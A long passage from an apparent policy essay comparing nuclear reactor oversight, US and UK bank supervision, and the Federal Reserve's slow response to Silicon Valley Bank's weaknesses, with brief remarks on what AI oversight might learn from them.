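Future changes to the oversight process may get less attention. The commissioners decided that revisions are generally no longer policy matters that need their vote, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. Staff will inform them instead, sometimes in notes that the public may not see.

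### What the colors miss

Before the new system started, NRC chairman Shirley Jackson objected that the method could assess only problems with hardware or problems that affected it (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 1999). It did not seem to cover sleeping or inattentive operators, like those at Peach Bottom, or the breakdown of a whole program, such as the one for correcting faults.

The NRC responded by labeling findings by their underlying cause. It tracks three "cross-cutting" areas, which affect every cornerstone: human performance, how well a plant finds and fixes problems, and whether employees feel free to raise safety concerns. If a site has 20 findings in a year that trace back to human performance, or 12 to poor problem-solving, the agency calls this a theme. If the theme appears in three consecutive half-yearly reviews, the NRC declares a cross-cutting issue. If the issue persists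 for another six months, the NRC may ask the owner to assess its safety culture, the shared attitudes that determine whether people put safety first. None of these steps changes the plant's category in the Action Matrix.

So a serious weakness in management can go on for well over a year with few consequences. GAO's 2006 audit, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, described safety culture as a significant weakness of the oversight process, and the NRC was only then taking its first major step to address it. Inspectors now examine safety culture more closely at plants in the third and fourth categories, but a plant reaches those categories only after a yellow or red result. The 2026 revision may also make themes rarer, because only recorded findings count toward the 20 or the 12, and inspectors now record fewer problems. They also sort causes into three groups instead of 23, which leaves less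 room for disagreement but gives less detail about what is going wrong.

Overlapping faults are another difficulty. Suppose a pump and its backup are both broken for a week because of two unrelated mistakes. The NRC grades each finding as if the other machine had been working, though the danger was that both were out at once. In its 2021 technical basis, the agency relied on the Action Matrix to add up such risks. But green findings have never added up to a more serious category in the matrix, and since January white findings have not added up to anything beyond the second category.

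The commissioners disagreed from the start about how to treat minor problems. Jackson and her colleague Edward McGaffigan wanted to continue research into whether many minor problems could together signal a serious one, but they were in the minority. Another commissioner, Nils Diaz, thought the new process looked robust enough without the research. The minor signs that piled up at Davis-Besse suggest that Jackson and McGaffigan were right.

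Deciding whether a problem is minor or green, at the bottom of the scale, also remained subjective. King reports that the NRC's regions recorded very different numbers of green findings, and that the gap was widest in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but the effect fades as inspectors leave. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of green findings identified by NRC inspectors fell sharply and then rose again, while the number revealed by equipment trouble changed much less. The pandemic explains part of the swing. Some of the rest probably comes from how inspectors interpreted the threshold, so a count of green findings is a poor measure of a plant's safety.

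### Whether plants managed the indicators

McGaffigan also worried that owners might try to "manage indicators". He expected only about ten inspection findings a year to affect the grades of the country's 103 reactors, so the indicators would largely determine the grades. He hoped that there were too many indicators to manage. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same danger, in which effort follows whatever is measured. An operator who knows that a fourth scram will turn an indicator white might hesitate to shut down a reactor that is behaving oddly.

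The average number of indicators per year that were worse than green was 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014, according to King. Most of this improvement looks real. Events that could have led to a serious accident also became much rarer, which should not have happened if plants had only learned to report better numbers. NRC inspectors who checked the reported figures also found few errors, and very few of those would have changed an indicator's color. These checks would not catch a plant that reported accurate figures while neglecting something that no indicator covered. In 2026 the NRC abolished the separate procedure for the checks and moved the important parts into other inspections.

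A larger problem is that the grades no longer distinguish much between plants. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) lists 90 of 95 reactors in the NRC's top category for 2025 and the other five in the second. That is the correct result if nearly every reactor is safe, but a scale on which almost every plant gets the top grade gives little warning about which one is getting worse. In 2025 NRC staff planned to replace the indicators with better ones, then dropped the wholesale revision after plant owners said the agency already had access to the data it needed.

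### Bank ratings

Bank supervisors still use something closer to SALP. Since 1979 US agencies have graded banks under a system now called CAMELS, after its six parts: capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (having enough cash when customers want it) and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners grade each part from 1 (the best) to 5, then give the bank an overall grade on the same scale. For the overall grade, they decide how much each part matters at that bank, giving special weight to management, rather than averaging the six.

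A poor grade can bring a bank more frequent examinations, higher deposit insurance premiums and trouble getting a merger approved. Unlike the NRC's colors, the grades are secret. Secrecy keeps investors from misusing the grades, as plant owners complained they did with the colors, but it also makes inconsistent grading hard for outsiders to notice. Researchers with access to the grades have found such inconsistencies.

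The Federal Reserve has a separate system for the parent companies of large banks, generally those with at least $100 billion in assets. It grades each company separately on capital, liquidity, and governance and controls, the last of which covers the board, senior management and risk management. The possible grades are "broadly meets expectations", "conditionally meets expectations", "deficient-1" and "deficient-2". Until November 2025, a single deficient grade of either kind meant that the company was not "well managed", a legal status it needs to expand freely into new businesses and make certain acquisitions. The Board of Governors then changed the rule so that a company with one deficient-1 grade, even for governance and controls, can still count as well managed. A company with a deficient-2 grade still loses the status.

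Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, had argued that the ratings did not match the banks' condition. Many large companies had lost their well-managed status even though their capital and liquidity were satisfactory. Governance is also the grade that depends most on an examiner's opinion, and the old rule let that opinion block a company's growth. A less drastic penalty might make examiners more willing to give a bad grade when a company deserves one.

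Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, opposed the change. Bad management often shows up before losses do, so satisfactory capital is weak evidence that a company is well run. In the summer of 2022, the Fed graded Silicon Valley Bank's parent company deficient-1 for governance and controls but not deficient for capital or liquidity. The bank failed the following March. Under the new rule, the parent would not have lost its well-managed status because of those grades alone. The limits on expansion that came with losing that status also gave companies a strong reason to fix weaknesses that didn't break a specific rule.

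The critics have the better case on this point. Capital and liquidity already have numerical rules, and the governance grade covers much of what those rules miss. But its defenders cannot calculate how much more likely a bank with a deficient grade is to fail, so they struggle to show that any particular penalty is proportionate. The NRC has the same problem with safety culture, and it too attaches no significant automatic penalty to a bad result.

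More detailed instructions to examiners would not solve this. Tarullo warns that agencies' attempts to systematize supervision can discourage examiners from using their judgment and still burden banks with unnecessary demands.

The NRC could replace much of its managers' judgment with arithmetic because engineers had already identified the main ways a reactor core can melt and estimated the probability of each step. Owners could dispute the inputs and still accept the method. Where the NRC had no such model, as with safety culture, it went back to counting findings and asking for assessments. Bank examiners have good measures of capital and liquidity but no comparable model of how poor governance leads to failure, and AI supervisors would start without even an agreed measure of risk. A formula adopted without a model would still depend on somebody's judgment about what to count and where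 to set the thresholds, and firms would learn to meet it. Until a model exists, a supervisor does better to have qualified people choose the grade and give their reasons in writing.

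## Judging a whole firm: the UK bank supervisor

British bank supervisors work in much the same way. Staff at the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) study the whole firm, judge how close it is to failing, and write to its board about the risks they want it to deal with. They have no formula for turning a bank's faults into a grade. When the PRA opened in April 2013, it took over bank supervision from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which had held that role before and during the financial crisis.

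### The Financial Services Authority's failures

Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that borrowed much of its money from financial markets instead of savers. When lending in those markets fell sharply in the summer of 2007, it could not replace the money, and in September the Bank of England had to lend to it to keep it from failing. The government nationalized it a few months later.

The FSA's internal auditors examined its supervision of Northern Rock since January 2005. 4NI's *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock* (2008) reports that they found supervisors had not pressed the bank's management hard enough about the threat that changing markets posed to its business model. The supervisors' managers had not properly checked their work. Too few people worked on the bank, and nobody recorded some key meetings, according to *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*. About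 eighteen months before the rescue, an FSA panel had chosen the lightest level of supervision for Northern Rock and lengthened the gap between major reviews of the bank from two years to three (The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*).

The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that this work was not acceptable. But he said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*).

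The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which failed in October 2008, was far larger than Northern Rock. The government put in £45.5 billion to prevent its collapse, and by December 2011 that stake was worth about £20 billion. Adair Turner, chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), wrote in the foreword to its report *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) that staff had carried out the FSA's approach badly at Northern Rock, but that at RBS they had almost always carried it out as intended and the approach itself was wrong.

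The FSA had assumed that financial markets were stable and that international capital rules would keep banks sound. So its senior managers gave little priority to whether banks could find cash in a crisis, and assigned too few supervisors and specialists to the biggest banks. Supervisors were too reluctant to challenge bank managers' judgments. The FSA also had to police how firms treated customers, which took priority while banks looked safe. Politicians wanted a "light touch". In June 2005 Callum McCarthy, then the FSA's chairman, assured Prime Minister Tony Blair in a letter that the agency used only a fraction of the resources that US regulators applied to banks of similar size.

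RBS's takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in 2007 is the clearest example of the FSA's deference. That April, ABN AMRO gave RBS "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information, and RBS went ahead after mostly failing to get anything more that was not already public. RBS did not need the FSA's approval, so the FSA never formally considered whether the risks were acceptable. Turner thought a determined FSA could arguably have stopped the deal by less direct means.

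The capital rules were bad too. Under the stricter definition that regulators adopted after the crisis, RBS's best-quality capital at the end of 2007 was about 2 percent of its risk-weighted assets. The new standards require a bank like RBS to have at least 9.5 percent in normal times or face limits on its dividends. Turner concluded that under those standards RBS could not have bid for ABN AMRO. Better supervision alone might not have saved the bank, because the rules let it operate with very little capital to absorb losses.

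Parliament split the FSA in two. The Financial Conduct Authority became responsible for how firms treat their customers, and the PRA for the soundness of banks and insurers. Turner hoped an agency with only that job would stay focused on it even when most people thought the risks were low.

### From potential impact to resolvability

The Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) describes how it supervises banks. Supervisors start with potential impact, the damage a firm could do to the British financial system by failing or by running its business unsafely. A score calculated from the firm's regular reports gives a provisional category from 1 to 4, which supervisors check against what else they know. The categories range from firms that could cause very significant disruption (category 1) to firms that could cause almost none by themselves (category 4).

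The category strongly influences how much attention a firm gets. Most firms in the lowest category are credit unions, which are savings and loan cooperatives. Software scans their reports for anything unusual, and supervisors generally examine an individual credit union only after an alert.

For larger firms, supervisors consider threats from outside, such as a recession or trouble at a supplier that many banks share, and then the firm's own business. They work out how it makes money, what risks it takes and how it funds itself. If the firm poses a greater risk to the system, they also test whether its forecasts are plausible and make their own projection of how it will do over the next few years. They compare it with similar firms, since a bank that earns far more than its rivals on the same kind of lending may be taking risks the others avoid. The FSA's staff had not followed up on this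 kind of analysis at Northern Rock.

Next, supervisors assess how the firm limits its risks, including the role of its board, senior managers and risk control systems. When they consider its culture, they look at whether people challenge accepted practices, whether the firm deals with problems in time, and whether the staff who control risk have real influence. The PRA does not regard any particular culture as the right one.

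Supervisors treat the numerical rules for capital and liquidity as a starting point. The PRA forms its own view of how much capital a firm needs and how much cash and easily sold assets it should hold, so a bank that meets the standard ratios may still have to hold more. Supervisors also check whether the bank could keep its important services going through a disruption such as a cyberattack.

The last element is resolvability, or how easily the authorities could manage the firm's failure without serious disruption or public money. The Bank of England chooses a plan for each bank. A small bank would normally go through insolvency, and the deposit insurance scheme would aim to pay most customers within seven days. For a large one, the Bank of England might transfer the business to a buyer, or make shareholders and creditors absorb the losses while the bank keeps operating. If there is a substantial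 obstacle to the plan, the firm has four months to propose a solution. If the proposal is not good enough, the Bank of England must impose a solution.

Suppose a mid-sized bank plans to triple its loans to property developers within three years. It complies with every capital and liquidity rule, but PRA supervisors find that its profit forecast holds only if property prices keep rising, and that its head of risk reports to the head of lending. They could require more capital and a more independent head of risk. If they believed these measures would not reduce the danger enough, they would expect the bank to change its plan.

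### Five stages before failure

Supervisors use these judgments to place each firm in one of the five stages of the Proactive Intervention Framework. The stage depends on how close the firm is to failing, not on its potential impact or resolvability, so a huge bank and a tiny one can be in the same stage.

| Stage | The PRA's judgment | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk to the firm's survival | Normal supervision, including plans for recovery and for an orderly failure |
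| 2 | Moderate risk | Closer supervision, extra reporting, a set period to fix weaknesses and an updated recovery plan |
| 3 | The firm's survival is at risk unless it acts | New managers or directors, limits on dividends, bonuses, growth or activities, and tighter capital or liquidity requirements |
| 4 | Imminent risk | Larger recovery measures on a timetable, such as selling assets or the whole firm, while the authorities finish preparing for its failure |
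| 5 | The firm is in resolution or winding up | The Bank of England uses its powers over failing banks, and the deposit insurance scheme may pay customers or fund the transfer of their accounts |

The NRC's Action Matrix also links categories to responses, but NRC staff need approval to depart from it. Under the PRA's looser framework, most of the measures at each stage are optional, and supervisors choose the ones that address the firm's actual problem. But a supervisor who wants to avoid a confrontation can also leave a bank in stage 2 for too long or choose the mildest measure.

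The PRA does not routinely tell the market, or even the firm, which stage the firm is in. One reason is that disclosure could destabilize a bank already under stress. But a bank that has not been told its stage cannot dispute it. American banks, by comparison, learn their own confidential ratings.

### The meeting and the letter

PRA staff make the main decisions about a firm at its Periodic Summary Meeting, which the firm does not attend. They discuss the major risks, agree on a supervisory strategy, and decide what the firm should fix and how much capital and liquidity it needs. Senior staff make the most important judgments. Specialists and independent advisers who do not supervise the firm from day to day then review the assessment, in case the supervisor has made a mistake or become too friendly with the bank. Northern Rock's supervisors had no adequate check of this kind.

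The PRA then writes to the firm, setting out the risks that concern it most and the action it requires. Firms with the lowest potential impact usually get a standard letter for their group. Other firms get individual letters, and the PRA expects these firms to make a named senior manager responsible for each main risk and action. It may ask how success or failure will affect that manager's pay. Firms can dispute the PRA's judgments, and it says it considers their arguments carefully, but it warns them not to treat the relationship as a negotiation.

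The Prudential Regulation Committee makes the most important decisions about the largest firms. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (2026), the Governor of the Bank of England chairs the 12-member committee. The other members are three deputy governors, a senior PRA adviser, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority, and six people appointed by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister. Bank of England staff are therefore in the minority.

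### Powers behind the letter

A firm must meet the Threshold Conditions at all times to keep its permission to operate. Among other things, they require it to conduct its business prudently and to have managers with adequate skills, experience and integrity. The PRA's Fundamental Rules are just as broad. Under Rule 6, a firm "must organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively".

In July 2025 the PRA fined the London branch of the reinsurer Barents £1.785 million for breaching Rule 6 and some more specific rules. Barents had not prepared properly for the effects of Brexit on its regulation and had filed some required reports late. Broad rules like Rule 6 give the PRA a legal basis for acting on its judgment.

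The PRA can also stop or restrict part of a single firm's business by imposing a requirement on the firm or changing its permission. It does not have to keep these powers as a last resort. Before using a formal power, the PRA considers whether the firm is likely to cooperate without it, how close the firm is to failing and how much damage its failure would do.

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the PRA order a review of a firm by outside experts, typically from a professional services company. The firm pays for the review and usually hires the experts itself. A review does not imply that the firm has done anything wrong. In 2023 the PRA said it was using these reviews more than before, especially at the most significant firms.

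In the year to February 2026, however, it ordered only 14 reviews, at an estimated cost of £7.0 million, down from 28 reviews costing £22.2 million the year before. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) notes that the number varies from year to year, so one low figure does not prove that it has changed its approach. The firms hired the experts in all 14 cases, which is a more lasting concern because an expert who hopes for more work from a bank has a reason to go easy on it. Having the PRA hire the experts directly, as it did in five of the previous year's reviews, reduces that problem.

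### Why the PRA lets firms fail

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects firms to be resilient, but it also expects some to fail, and it works with the Bank of England to make those failures orderly. By law, the PRA is explicitly not responsible for preventing every failure, and it says that it does not operate a "zero-failure regime".

This makes sense for banks because much of the harm from a bank failure can be avoided even if the failure itself can't. A failure hurts the public when people lose access to their savings and payments, borrowers lose credit, or panic spreads to other banks. If insurance repays depositors within days, or another bank takes over their accounts, the public avoids much of this harm, and the losses fall mainly on the failed bank's owners and creditors.

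Trying to save every bank would also do harm. If investors expect a rescue, a bank can take bigger risks, because its owners keep the profits and the public covers the worst losses. Supervisors who could never let a bank fail would have to demand so much capital, or forbid so much lending, that many sound borrowers could not get loans. They would also have a strong reason to refuse new banks. The PRA has authorized 81 new banks and credit unions since it opened, and some will probably fail.

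The principle works only if the plans for an orderly failure work. These plans are most convincing for a small bank that fails alone. Several small banks with the same bad loans could cause wider trouble, as happened in Britain in the 1990s. Nobody has yet had to use the plan for one of the country's largest banks.

Accepting that some banks will fail also gives poor supervisors an excuse when one does. The PRA must investigate events that suggest a regulatory failure and report to the Treasury, but a bank's collapse does not automatically count as a regulatory failure. A fair investigation would examine whether supervisors acted on what they knew and whether customers kept access to their money.

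No nuclear regulator could treat core damage this way, because nobody can keep a meltdown orderly. For AI developers, the principle would fit a company's bankruptcy but not a catastrophe caused by one of its models, unless somebody could reliably contain the damage.

### The Co-operative Bank

In 2009 the Co-operative Bank took over Britannia Building Society, a mortgage lender owned by its members, and acquired a large number of bad loans. Four years later it tried to buy more than 600 branches from Lloyds. The attempt collapsed and revealed a £1.5 billion shortfall in the Co-operative Bank's finances, according to City AM's *Regulator left Co-operative Bank ‘defenceless’ by regulator in Britannia merger*. The bank's bondholders had to cover the shortfall (Jones, 2019, *Co-op Bank report urges independent capital checks on banks*).

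The Treasury later ordered an independent review, and the PRA appointed Mark Zelmer, a former Canadian bank regulator, to carry it out. *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (Zelmer, 2019) covers May 2008 to November 2013. Zelmer concluded that the FSA's approach had left the bank "relatively defenceless" and that, in hindsight, somebody should have challenged the bank's due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before a takeover. He acknowledged that the FSA was "busy fighting many fires" at the time, according to Financial Reporter's *Long-awaited Co-Op Bank report reveals regulatory failures*.

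Co-op News' *Regulatory failures and the fall of the Co-op Bank* reports that Zelmer did not blame the FSA for the bank's crisis but thought it should have acted more strongly. The bank's executives had too much control, and its board challenged them too little. RBS had bought ABN AMRO after similarly poor checks only two years before the Britannia takeover, and the FSA had not stopped that deal either.

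The review is good evidence of what can happen when supervisors accept a bank's own view of a takeover, but it is a poor test of the PRA's method because the PRA existed for less than eight of the 67 months that Zelmer studied. Supervisors made mistakes in those months too, according to Central Banking's *BoE to improve supervision in light of bank's near-collapse*. Zelmer also knew that the bank had nearly collapsed, and his review, like others of troubled banks, leaves out supervisors' successes.

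Zelmer made eight recommendations. He wanted the PRA to consider more formal outside checks of the figures that banks report to it, since a supervisor with sound methods can still reach the wrong judgment if the figures are wrong. The PRA now sometimes orders section 166 reviews for this purpose. *Serious failings uncovered in FSA oversight of Co-op Bank’s near collapse* (Thomas, 2019) reports that Zelmer also warned regulators not to lose focus during long periods of calm.

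### Wyelands Bank

Wyelands Bank is a more direct test of the PRA. It belonged to the GFG Alliance, a group of metals and energy businesses. It began to wind down in March 2020, later repaid its depositors on the PRA's orders, and gave up its authorization in April 2024.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) publicly censured Wyelands in 2023 for significant regulatory failings and fined its former chief executive, Iain Hunter, £118,808 in 2024. In April 2025 it fined Jay Hambro, a former non-executive director, £72,000. The PRA said Hambro had failed to take proper care over the bank's policy on conflicts of interest with the rest of the GFG Alliance, how it counted its capital, and how it assessed large exposures, which are the sums it could lose if a single borrower or connected group failed.

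A troubled bank left the market and its depositors got their money back, which is the outcome the PRA's method aims for. But the case is weaker evidence for judgment-based supervision than it seems. Capital and large exposures have written rules, so the PRA did not have to object to conduct that was otherwise legal. The intervention was also not quick, since Hambro's failings lasted from July 2017 to February 2020. And nobody can know whether Wyelands would have failed if the PRA had left it alone.

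The fines are a change since RBS, when the FSA's lawyers found no case against senior managers that was likely to succeed. A bad commercial decision was not an offense unless it was clearly unreasonable or the process behind it was clearly deficient. Turner suggested automatic penalties, such as banning the directors of a failed bank from senior jobs in finance unless they could show that they had tried to prevent the failure. The PRA fined Hambro under a rule that requires individuals to act with "due skill, care and diligence", so it still had to prove personal fault. It raised the fine to deter others, but a £72,000 fine five years after the bank started to close probably won't deter many bank directors.

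### Fewer staff and less frequent reviews

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises 1,254 firms, including 284 banks and 352 credit unions. The firms pay fees that fund its budget, which is about £347 million for 2026/27, 1 percent less than the year before. The PRA is cutting about 140 jobs this year, taking its budgeted staff from 1,527 to 1,385, after cutting 55 the year before.

The savings will help pay for new technology, including a system that puts supervisors' information and analysis in one place. Better tools could make up for some of the lost staff, especially on routine work. But the job cuts come this year, while the system is only now moving from design into delivery. The Prudential Regulation Committee concluded that the PRA had adequate resources in 2025/26, but that was the year before the larger cut. The committee also warned that the Bank of England's wider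 technology program would limit how fast the PRA could carry out some of its own projects.

In March 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) began moving larger firms from a summary meeting every year to one every two years. Some had already switched, and eventually all of them will. The PRA argues that supervisors' plans usually run for longer than a year, and that fewer formal reviews will leave more time for finding and fixing important risks. Supervisors will still hold regular discussions with firms and can arrange extra meetings.

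The FSA lengthened the gap between its reviews of Northern Rock shortly before the bank collapsed, which is an obvious warning about the longer cycle. The comparison is not exact, because FSA staff paid the bank too little attention between reviews, while PRA supervisors are supposed to update each firm's stage regularly. Still, a bank can get into trouble in much less than two years, and the PRA is working on its response to the unusually fast bank runs of 2023. The longer cycle would be safer if any move to a worse stage automatically brought the next summary meeting forward.

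Since 2023 the PRA has also had a legal duty, secondary to keeping firms sound, to support the international competitiveness and growth of the UK economy, so far as is reasonably possible and in line with international standards. The PRA argues that growth depends on a stable financial system, and some of its growth measures seem harmless. For example, it deleted 37 underused or duplicate reporting forms. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Woods (2026), then the PRA's chief executive, put the savings from this first round of cuts to banks' reporting at about £26 million a year. The PRA also now approves senior managers in an average of 28 days, down from 62.

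The Lords committee had asked for more, including a culture that is "not unduly risk-averse" and supervisors who know the industry better. It recommended a formal scheme to exchange staff with firms and wanted supervisors to change posts less often. Woods replied that the PRA already exchanges some staff, but that a large scheme could create conflicts of interest and lead to capture. The PRA still moves managers who supervise firms after at most five years, half the limit the NRC now sets for resident inspectors, so a bank's managers may know its history better than its supervisors do.

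The main argument against the growth objective is that the FSA faced similar pressure. Turner's account of RBS describes frequent political demands to avoid "unnecessary" burdens that might make British finance less competitive. The PRA is better protected than the FSA was, because the law puts soundness first and capital rules are much stricter. But the pressure can affect everyday choices that the legal ranking of objectives does not settle, such as how many people to assign to a bank or how hard to press its managers.

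The PRA's survey of firms will not show whether this is happening. In 2025, 95 percent of the firms that replied said they had an effective relationship with the PRA, but RBS would probably have said the same about the FSA in 2006. Woods accepted that some people would be skeptical of such results.

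## Acting before a firm fails: Silicon Valley Bank

British supervisors can demand more of a bank as it moves through the PRA's five stages. American supervisors also escalate, from informal requests to formal and finally compulsory measures. They found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) more than a year before it failed on March 10, 2023, but were still drafting their first enforcement action when it closed.

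### From conversation to compulsion

The Federal Reserve assigns each large bank a team that meets its managers regularly and reads their internal reports. The team raises many concerns only in these meetings. For important problems, it sends the bank a written finding called a matter requiring attention (MRA), or a matter requiring immediate attention (MRIA) if the problem is more urgent. Under the definitions in the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG and SVB Governance and Risk Management Target Supervisory Letter* (2023), examiners may turn an MRA into an MRIA if the bank does too little about it or circumstances change.

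| Step | What it means for the bank | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An informal request | The bank's supervisory team |
| MRA or MRIA | A written demand to fix a problem, within a reasonable period or at once | The regional Reserve Bank, after examiners and managers discuss the evidence |
| Rating downgrade | Possible limits on expansion, and usually enforcement | Formally the Reserve Bank, but in practice Board of Governors staff must agree |
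| Informal enforcement | A memorandum of understanding, in which the bank commits itself to repairs | The Reserve Bank, the Board's supervision and legal staff, and any state regulator involved |
| Formal enforcement | A written agreement, a cease-and-desist order or a fine | The Board of Governors, or senior officials acting for it |

The rating usually determines whether a bank faces enforcement. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the Fed generally takes informal action against a bank with an overall CAMELS rating of 3 and formal action against one with a 4 or 5. If a large bank's parent company is rated deficient-1, officials are expected to take informal action or justify not doing so.

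Findings carry no immediate penalty. Under rules in place since 2021, the Fed also will not take enforcement action merely because a bank ignored supervisory guidance. The bank must have broken a law or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound" practice. The Comptroller's office has had enforceable standards for governance and risk management at large national banks since 2014, but the Fed has not issued its own. In a follow-up that November, also titled *Bank Supervision* (GAO, 2024), the auditors concluded that the lack of Fed standards may have delayed action against SVB. Fed officials replied that large bank holding companies are already subject to such rules and that the Fed can act against any unsafe practice.

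### A bank that met the rules

SVB, based in California, served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with a median of 33 percent at 19 similar banks. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor for each type of account. At the end of 2022, 94 percent of SVB's deposits were uninsured, about twice the share for the banking industry. Uninsured depositors have good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and most of SVB's were in the same industry.

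The bank had put much of this money into long-dated government and mortgage bonds. The US government backed them, but they could still lose value when interest rates rose. SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, which means they would lose roughly 6.2 percent of their value for every percentage point that rates rose. A rise of 2.5 points would therefore reduce the value of a $100 billion portfolio by about $15.5 billion.

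SVB reported $15 billion of equity at the end of 2022. Tarullo notes that its equity would have been minus $3 billion if its securities had been valued at market prices. Its parent still reported a main capital ratio of 12 percent, above the average for similar banks, because the rules let it leave out losses on bonds it had not sold. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank had removed hedges that would have offset some of the losses. The bank also had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

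### What supervisors knew, and when

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised SVB with California's state regulator. Most of these dates come from the Federal Reserve's own review of its supervision.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | SVB enters the Fed's program for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. A new team will take over in July. |
| May 2021 | The old team again grades the bank 2 overall and 1, the best grade, for liquidity. |
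| October–November 2021 | The new team considers a deficient-1 grade for the parent's governance, but officials postpone the decision. |
| November 2, 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on liquidity, two of them urgent. |
| May 31, 2022 | They issue urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
| July 2022 | SVB fails its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. |
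| August 17, 2022 | Supervisors grade the parent deficient-1 for governance and the bank 3 overall. Work on a memorandum of understanding begins at about this time. |
| November 15, 2022 | They issue an MRA on SVB's interest-rate modeling. |
| December 1, 2022 | The team warns senior officials that liquidity would be SVB's greatest exposure in a recession. |

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. That evening the bank told regulators that it expected withdrawals of another $100 billion on March 10, and the regulators closed it that day.

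SVB had 31 open findings when it closed, 12 of them urgent, not counting four on consumer protection. Six concerned liquidity, one concerned interest-rate modeling, and 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity. Judging by their titles, none required the bank to hold fewer long-dated bonds or rely less on uninsured deposits.

In the House Oversight Committee's *JRN Testimony re SVB Supervision* (2023), Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, complained that supervisors had neither prioritized their findings nor directed them at the risks that led to the failure. His organization has an interest in narrower supervision, but the list supports him on this point.

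### Missing the risk, checking the paperwork, waiting

When the Federal Reserve (2023) announced its review, it said that supervisors had not fully appreciated some of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses and had done too little about others they had found. The supervisors also spent too much effort on the bank's procedures and too little on its finances.

The main danger was that SVB's bonds were losing value while its depositors could withdraw their money overnight. Tarullo reports that, according to the Fed's Inspector General, supervisors were reassured by the safety of government-backed bonds and did not realize that rising rates would reduce the cash SVB could get for them. Fed staff in Washington had a model that indicated a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but nobody followed up.

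By December 2022 the San Francisco team had most of the relevant information. It noted in a memo that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that SVB's bonds had lost value. But according to the Fed's review, the team warned of higher funding costs and lower earnings, not of a run that could close the bank in two days.

The 2021 liquidity examination shows supervisors' preference for procedure. It covered how SVB managed its liquidity risk, separately from how much cash and easily sold assets the bank had. The findings dealt with stress tests, limits and emergency plans. Better ones might have helped SVB's managers see the danger, but the bank could also have improved its documents while its finances got worse.

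SVB similarly changed the assumptions in its models. A bank with $25 billion on hand fails a liquidity stress test that assumes customers will withdraw $30 billion in a month, but with the same cash it passes if the test assumes withdrawals of $20 billion. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, SVB repeatedly failed its liquidity test from July 2022. It began to arrange more funding, but too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions. It also changed the assumptions in its interest-rate model after unfavorable results.

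Tarullo can hardly imagine a clearer warning. Yet supervisors took no action over the shortfall in July, and may have accepted the managers' argument that it was "operational" rather than real. They issued the MRA on interest-rate modeling in November, without marking it urgent. In January 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, staff planned to lower the bank's grade for sensitivity to market risk, but SVB failed before they did so.

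Supervisors recognized the weak governance in time but were slow to act. They could have downgraded the parent company in autumn 2021 but didn't do so until August 2022. They then spent about seven months on the memorandum of understanding, partly because they wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it.

Issuing the memorandum sooner might not have saved SVB. The draft covered governance and liquidity management, so the bank could have signed it and kept its bonds. By August 2022 rates had already risen sharply, and selling the bonds would have turned paper losses into real ones. SVB could have reduced the risk much more cheaply in 2021, but supervisors were not asking it to then.

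### Why they were slow

Inexperience probably explains much of the failure to see the risk. Until 2021, the Fed mostly drew SVB's examiners from staff who worked on smaller banks, and it spent fewer hours on SVB each year from 2017 to 2019 while the bank grew. It canceled some examinations during the pandemic. The new team was supposed to have 20 people but had 15 in December 2022. Across the Fed, supervisory staff fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022 while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

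Senior officials did not notice the problem either. The Board's staff rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022 and praised the SVB team's "superior ability". The same staff took part in decisions about SVB, so they were partly rating their own work.

Supervisors' demand for agreement and more evidence better explains their slow response. The supervisory team, the Board's staff, the Reserve Bank's staff and a committee overseeing large banks all took part in the 2021 decision to postpone the downgrade. They thought they lacked the evidence to overturn a satisfactory grade that the previous team had given only months earlier. Each official may have had a sensible reason to wait, but nobody had to take responsibility for the delay.

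Many staff blamed signals from senior officials, telling the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021, for example, staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

No formal policy required this, and the review also says that the effect on SVB is hard to judge. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, a post on the specialist blog bankregblog, called these conclusions the review's most interesting but also its "most nebulous". Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in July 2022, so this explanation put much of the blame on his predecessor's tenure, though the delays continued after Barr took over. Tarullo notes that supervisors of SVB, Signature Bank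 and First Republic Bank, which all failed in spring 2023, fell short under both Republican and Democratic appointees.

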